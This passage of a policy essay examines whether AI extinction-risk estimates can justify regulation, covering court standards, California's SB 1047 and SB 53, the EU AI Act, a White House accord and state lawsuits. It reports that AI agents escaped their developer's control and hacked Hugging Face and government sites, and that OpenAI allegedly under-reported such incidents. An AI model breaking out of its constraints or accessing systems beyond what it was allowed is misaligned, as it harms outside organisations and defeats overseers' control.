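Even a well-explained probability may not help an official decide whether to adopt a rule, because that depends on how much the rule would change the risk. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk from AI at 5%, and both think there is a 70% chance that the government will make testing mandatory. One thinks the risk is 2% with testing and 12% without it, which averages to 5%. The other thinks the risk is 5% either way. Only the first has a reason to support the rule. An official who heard only "5%" might consider that risk tolerable and reject the rule. If the first forecaster is right, the risk would then be 12%.

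So officials should ask for two numbers, the risk with a rule and the risk without it. The wording matters because a government is more likely to adopt strict rules if AI already looks dangerous. Someone asked for "the risk if testing becomes mandatory" may therefore imagine a world where AI looks dangerous and give a high number, even if they think testing helps. Similarly, people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home, mainly because they were already ill. A better question is how the risk would change if the government adopted the rule now, with everything else as it is.

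Comparing the rule with no precautions wouldn't work, because AI, unlike an asteroid, has no course it follows if people do nothing. Grey and Segerie list institutional responses among the assumptions that p(doom) estimates are most sensitive to. When Carlsmith gave premise 4 a probability of 65%, for instance, he was already allowing for regulation, market pressure and people learning from earlier accidents.

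This matters if an official uses the chain to assess a rule. If testing would lower premise 4 from 65% to 50%, the final estimate falls from 5.1% to 4.0%. But if Carlsmith already expected governments to require tests, the official has counted the same safeguard twice. A more workable baseline is the law on a given date, with companies behaving as the forecaster expects them to under that law. People will still disagree about what companies would do, but they will be comparing the rule with the same alternative.

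### A test for an explained forecast

An official could check a forecast against six requirements:

1. It defines the event and gives a date.
2. It lists the evidence.
3. It shows the steps from the evidence to the number.
4. It reports what informed people who disagree think, and why.
5. It estimates the risk with and without the proposed policy.
6. It names signs that would raise or lower the number.

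The table applies them to some of the estimates already discussed. Li Gan's 2026 study of a ceiling on monthly risk compared an 8% chance of catastrophe under one strategy with 75% at full speed.

| Estimate | Event and date | Evidence | Steps | Dissent | Policy effect | Signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger's post, over 10% | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Tournament experts' median, 3% | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
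| Carlsmith in 2021, 5% | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | partly |
| Bates, 1.6% | partly | partly | yes | yes | no | partly |
| Gan, 8% and 75% | yes | partly | yes | partly | yes | partly |

The tournament does not meet the requirement to show the steps in the reasoning. Its participants wrote down their reasons, but no single line of reasoning produced the median, and two people who both said 3% may have disagreed about nearly everything. Bates's estimate has no date, and its evidence is a small survey. Gan's estimate meets the policy requirement, but its main inputs come from other people's judgements.

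Naming signs in advance matters because people can easily fit an event to a forecast afterwards. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a pessimist could say that AI had started seeking access nobody had given it, as in premise 4. An optimist could say that people had noticed and responded, which counts against premise 5. If both had said beforehand what they would make of such an incident, at least one might have had to change their estimate. Carlsmith partly did this by saying that learning one of the premises was false would be a great relief, but did not list events to watch for.

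Carlsmith also deliberately left out ways to lower the risk. A forecaster could add them to his analysis by estimating the probability of each of the six premises twice, once under present law and once with the proposed rule in force. Anyone who doubted the rule could then see which premise it was supposed to change, and by how much.

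## What courts and governments have required before acting

An American agency that restricted AI because of a forecast would probably have to defend the forecast in court. Judges have reviewed uncertain predictions about chemicals, cars and medicines for decades, and their decisions give some idea of how they would treat an estimate of extinction risk.

### A significant risk

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, but evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best", according to ELR's summary of the resulting case, *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980). OSHA relied instead on a general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was to assume that no level was safe unless industry could prove otherwise,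 and to set the limit as low as companies could manage.

In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workplace exposure to benzene. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk". He wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. According to the official summary of the decision, OSHA had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not", and could not make industry prove that a safe level existed.

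On the numbers alone, both medians from the 2022 tournament would count as significant. The AI experts' 3% is 30 times one in a thousand, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is nearly four times. The sceptical developer's 0.01%, or one in 10,000, lies between Stevens's two examples, so they don't settle whether it is significant.

But an agency would also need evidence that the true risk is probably that high, which is different from showing that the expected risk is high. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that the extinction risk is 5% and a 60% chance that it is practically zero. The expected risk is 2%, or 20 times one in a thousand, but read literally, the rule would stop them from acting because the risk is more likely than not insignificant. If they instead thought there was a 60% chance of a 0.2% risk and a 40% chance of none, the expected risk would be only 0.12%, but they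 could act. Although a judge is unlikely to do this arithmetic, it shows that the benzene standard fits poorly with expected value, especially when a danger is probably absent but could be enormous.

Stevens did not require anything close to scientific certainty, and he allowed OSHA to err on the side of protecting workers if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported its assumptions. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are reputable scientists, but a judge could reasonably decide either way on whether their estimates are scientific thought or only the opinions of scientists. Narayanan and Kapoor raise roughly the same question. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the plurality had made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty, and people who fear extinction could make the same objection on behalf of everyone.

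The lower court had gone further. According to the copy of the opinion at FindLaw, it said OSHA could not pursue "absolutely risk-free workplaces regardless of costs" and should weigh the limit's benefits against its costs. In 1980 the Supreme Court left open whether the law on workplace toxins required that comparison, and a year later, in a case about cotton dust, it decided that the law did not. So an American regulator does not always have to do the cost-benefit calculation that defenders of judged probabilities recommend, but it may first have to show that there is a risk worth regulating.

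The benzene decision interprets a workplace safety statute, and Congress has not passed a similar one for AI. An agency that tried to halt AI development under an older, vaguer law would also have to satisfy *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. A halt would surely be such a decision, so the agency would need that permission however good its evidence was.

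### A reasoned explanation

Three years after the benzene case, the Supreme Court reviewed an agency's decision to repeal a rule rather than issue one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. When it became clear that nearly all manufacturers would choose belts that passengers could detach, the agency decided that the benefits were too uncertain and dropped the whole requirement. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Court sent the decision back because the agency had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

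Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how it got from the facts to its choice. Its decision fails if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives reasons that contradict the evidence. The Court accepted that data often won't settle a question and that officials must then use judgement, but it did not let the agency "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'" as a justification.

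This standard comes closer than the benzene standard to requiring the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor want. An agency that ordered a halt because experts put the risk at 3% wouldn't have to convince the developer, but it would have to say why it preferred their estimate to the superforecasters'. It would also have to consider mandatory testing, as the traffic agency should have considered airbags, and explain why testing wasn't enough. In another 1983 case, about the storage of nuclear waste, the Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The halt might therefore survive review if the agency published a chain of reasoning like Carlsmith's, with evidence for each premise and a reply to critics, but probably not if it cited only a median estimate.

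*State Farm* also protects people who want to keep a safety rule, since an agency needs reasons to repeal one. But the duty is weaker when there has never been a rule. Judges review an agency's refusal to start regulating very leniently, so a citizen who puts the risk at 10% would find it much harder to get a rule made than a developer would to get one struck down. The duty also doesn't bind the president, who is not an agency under the relevant statute. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026), and no court could have made him give the kind of reasoned explanation the traffic agency owed.

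### More than a hypothesis

Courts in the European Union have dealt more directly with precaution. In the 1990s, farmers fed animals small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. Scientists worried that this would breed resistant bacteria, which might spread to people and make human medicines useless. In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned several of the antibiotics, including virginiamycin, made by Pfizer. Pfizer sued and lost in the Court of First Instance (2002). According to a case summary from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP 2002), the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including that the EU institutions hadn't given adequate reasons for the ban.

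*Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, quotes the judges' view that a risk assessment need not provide "conclusive scientific evidence" that the danger is real. But the judges also ruled out any measure based on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". When the evidence is stronger than conjecture but not conclusive, officials have to assess both how probable the harm is and how serious it would be.

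The EU's scientific committee concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate danger. The court allowed the Council to disagree because it had given specific reasons with comparable scientific support. So European officials could act on the experts' 3% even if a scientific panel preferred 0.38%, but they would have to answer the panel's arguments on their merits.

It is hard to say whether extinction from AI is "purely hypothetical" in this sense. Nobody had shown that virginiamycin in pig feed had killed a patient, but scientists understood how bacteria pass resistance to each other and could observe it in the laboratory. No AI has taken over the world either, but some steps in the argument about AI have similar support, such as the laboratory demonstrations of strategic deception that Uuk and colleagues reviewed. The later steps, in which people fail to regain control and lose power for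 good, are much closer to conjecture. A European court might therefore accept the evidence as grounds for rules against deceptive systems but not for a worldwide halt.

The European Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution would make a halt even harder to defend. Under it, measures should be proportionate to the level of protection that officials have chosen, consistent with how they treat similar dangers, and based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Officials should review the measures as the science improves and decide who has to produce the missing evidence. The guidance allows for cases where a total ban is the only possible response. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition on superintelligence would at least end once scientists agreed that the technology was safe. But the institute's statement doesn't specify who would have to do the research, and the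 companies with the most advanced systems would have less reason to do it if they couldn't sell the result.

### The lighter test for legislatures

The American standards bind agencies, but Congress could ignore most of them. Judges uphold a law that only affects business if it has any conceivable rational basis. The Supreme Court said in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that a legislature may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Congress could therefore halt the training of large models without holding a hearing if enough of its members found Hubinger's 10% estimate convincing.

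The test is stricter if the law restricts speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the source code of encryption software counts as speech, but it is unsettled whether a model's weights do too. If they do, a government that limited open release would have to meet the Supreme Court's standard in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) by showing that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction would actually reduce them. The first condition resembles the European one. A p(doom) estimate does not address the second. The government might therefore owe a better explanation to a programmer who wants to publish a model than to a company that wants to train one in private, even though a halt would cost the company far more.

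European lawmakers have less freedom than Congress. The Council enacted the antibiotics ban, but the court still checked the science. Leonelli's article on later pesticide cases, *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats precaution as a limit built into the broad discretion EU institutions have over risk.

Legislatures have the least expertise but the most freedom to speculate, which may seem odd. The usual defence is that voters can remove legislators and that legislators are entitled to decide how much risk the country should accept, but Narayanan and Kapoor would not be satisfied by this.

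### California's two bills

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California had to decide whether to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and withhold it if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass deaths from an AI-assisted biological weapon. Its supporters in the legislature gave no probability of such harm. They wrote that future AI might make biological weapons easier to build, and left developers to work out when a risk became unreasonable.

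Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of where people would use them. He also wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which means evidence about what AI can do and how fast it is improving. Estimates of p(doom) from the bill's supporters would not have met that request.

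Newsom then asked a group of academics to write a report on how to regulate advanced AI. They published it in June 2025, and the legislature relied on it in the findings of SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The academics recommended transparency, accident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They argued that governments don't have to observe a harm before acting, since nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They were unsure whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but thought inaction would be very harmful if they were. The academics used this argument, which is close to Price's reasoning about high stakes, to support disclosure.

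SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. Extinction would qualify, but so would much smaller disasters, so lawmakers did not have to decide how likely extinction is.

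Newsom's objection to singling out large models can't have been decisive, because SB 53 uses the same threshold as the vetoed bill, 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. The bigger difference is that SB 53 neither requires developers to be able to shut a model down nor bars them from releasing one. When Newsom signed it, the evidence was better and the burden on developers was lighter, so it is impossible to tell which persuaded him, though the combination is what Narayanan and Kapoor's sliding scale would predict.

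### Systemic risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but no probability appears in its rules. A "systemic risk" comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and could seriously affect health, safety, rights or society on a large scale. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and they can also designate a model as posing systemic risk after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

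The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Its preamble lists weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and loss of control among the possible harms. The voluntary code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 asks companies to estimate the probability and severity of these harms for their own models, in words, as a score or as a distribution. The EU thus leaves the difficult estimate to the developer, who knows the most about the model but also has the strongest incentive to estimate a low risk.

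The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its first known inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents. The EU's AI Office sent both companies questions after their agents hacked outside organisations, according to an account linked in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

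Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to these hacks, which happened during tests, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. If the exemption covers them, the law is weakest at the stage that people who fear a loss of control consider most dangerous.

### A voluntary accord

The US government has preferred to ask companies for promises. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, it set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI systems, but kept the framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish it, arguing that the process should be transparent. They had a good point, since citizens can't judge a review whose criteria are secret, whether they are sceptics or fear that the reviews are too lenient.

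On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes four layers of protection and adds that the signatories left room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

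Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the reason Meta head Mark Zuckerberg gave at the White House was the need to persuade people that the technology works as intended. That is a reason to reassure the public whether or not the danger is real, and a company could accept it without believing any estimate of p(doom).

On 3 December the White House set dates for some of the promises, Reuters reported. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work up to a month before those standards are in place.

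Because the accord is voluntary, the government doesn't owe the companies the justification it would owe for restricting them. Citizens who think the risk is high might object that they are getting promises instead of a law.

### What leaders said

Trump's language about AI changed a good deal in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called the fear of extinction a hoax, and 15 days later he signed the accord. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. After talks with President Xi Jinping that month, he said the two countries had agreed that they needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

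Trump came to accept that AI posed risks that needed managing, but not that the government should force companies to manage them. There is no sign that a probability estimate persuaded him. Between his first remark and his last, he heard from the heads of AI companies, his party lost control of Congress, and he negotiated with Xi. Any of these might have influenced him more than a forecast.

In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI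 legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The essay argues from what models do now to what they might do later, so a reader can follow it without accepting any probability estimate. But an essay in a party journal does not have the force of law, and no court could make the Chinese government explain its decisions to its citizens.

### The states sue

State attorneys general in the United States acted without waiting for Congress, starting with Florida's James Uthmeier. In June 2026 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suit was mostly about harm to children and other users. On 28 September, after the summer's hacks, he went much further and asked the court for a temporary order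 to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

Florida's attorney general supported his request for an emergency order restricting ChatGPT by claiming that OpenAI's systems had already broken out of their constraints, hacked other organisations' servers and got into government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). He also claimed that OpenAI had admitted that it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

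The motion was still pending in mid-November. By then, OpenAI had said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If the motion contributed to that decision, a state got part of what it wanted before any judge weighed the evidence.

Eight more states sued in October over chatbots that had allegedly encouraged users to hurt themselves or others. They also asked for an order forbidding OpenAI to develop self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the strongest version of the precautionary principle would. The demand is surprisingly large for a case about what a chatbot told its users, since those conversations are little evidence of whether a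 self-improving system would be controllable.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the case centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents carried out over roughly two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 tests but had told the public about only 27. He accuses the company of breaking California's unfair competition law and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares.

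The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted each of the at least 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, the total would be about $265,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. Other ways of counting violations could make the total far larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up the profits from its alleged violations, and is seeking orders that would change how it works.

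*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may well be true, but it supports regulating the whole industry more than it helps OpenAI. The company also pointed to the detailed reports it had published about the attack.

To win a deception case against OpenAI, California Attorney General Rob Bonta has to show that the company told the public one thing and did another, and both sides can examine its records. He doesn't need to estimate the probability of extinction, and a developer who dismisses that risk could still lose such a case.

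### Company leaders' warnings as evidence

Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had filed a suit that does use a probability. They want the San Francisco Superior Court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the groups call unlawful, including building superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

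They quote Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". They also quote Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) also includes a warning by Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, about "civilization destruction".

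Plaintiffs can generally use a defendant's own statements against it. Amodei's 25% estimate doesn't have to be accurate for this purpose. If he believed it, Anthropic would struggle to claim it was unaware of the risk. This use avoids the main objection to forecasts, because Anthropic would not be paying for a belief it rejects. However, the estimate is poor evidence of the actual risk because it has no date or defined event. It also doesn't show what other companies believed. Meta's lawyers could quote the far lower estimate from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years.

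Before a judge considers any of this, the groups have to show that they are entitled to sue. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out a case from opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, who feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The court held that speculative fear of future harm was not an injury. California's unfair competition law lets private groups sue only if they have lost money or property, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending its resources on fighting the practice it complains about. This is probably why the four groups claim, as Swenson reports, that they have had to divert resources from other work.

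Judges have long been reluctant to stop a nuisance that hasn't happened yet unless the harm is very likely. A 25% chance might not be enough, even if the estimate comes from the head of the company. The hacks help the nonprofits' case because an attack on a government website is a harm that has already occurred. Public Citizen, one of the groups, announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), whose full headline mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction.

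Bot Mutiny found no ruling by 13 November. It also mentions another suit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. The companies could therefore face lawsuits for developing AI too fast as well as for agreeing to slow down. A law that limited all of them would remove the second problem, which is another reason a company that wants to slow down might prefer regulation to an informal agreement with its rivals.

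### What has moved governments

The table lists what officials and plaintiffs have relied on in each case.

| Measure | Status | Main stated grounds | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California | vetoed in 2024 | for the veto: too little evidence about capabilities, wrong models covered | none |
| SB 53, California | signed in 2025 | experts' report, foreseeable harm | none |
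| EU rules on systemic risk | enforceable since August 2026 | capabilities, measured partly by computing power | none |
| White House Accord | voluntary, signed in September 2026 | public confidence | none reported |
| Florida's motion | pending in mid-November 2026 | incidents, OpenAI's alleged admission | none reported |
| California's suit | filed in November 2026 | incidents, misleading statements | none reported |
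| Nonprofits' suit | filed in November 2026 | incidents, company leaders' warnings | Amodei's 25% |

Lawmakers have written numbers into law, including 10²⁵ operations, 50 deaths and $1 billion, but these are all quantities that people can count. A developer who disputes whether a model is above the EU's computation threshold can settle the question by adding up the operations used to train it.

P(doom) may still have had an influence. Lawyers choose the grounds most likely to hold up in court, whatever first alarmed their clients, and suits over past conduct cite past events. Hubinger's estimate helped frighten Congress in September, and an official who privately believes in a 10% risk may find it easier to defend a rule by pointing to a hack. The warnings and the hacks became public within a few months of each other, so the timing doesn't help separate their effects.

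Estimates of AI extinction risk circulated for years before 2026 without leading to a binding limit on AI development. Despite alarm among its members, Congress had not imposed one by early December, and the bill to ban superintelligence had not passed. Expert advice led to a mild law in California. After the hacks, officials who had been suing over chatbots began asking judges to control which models a company may build.

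The hacks support some of these requests better than others. They show that OpenAI failed to contain its agents during tests, which is direct evidence for requests about how it should run tests. The nonprofits want the most drastic remedy, so they have to argue that worse is coming. They are the only ones known to have quoted a percentage.
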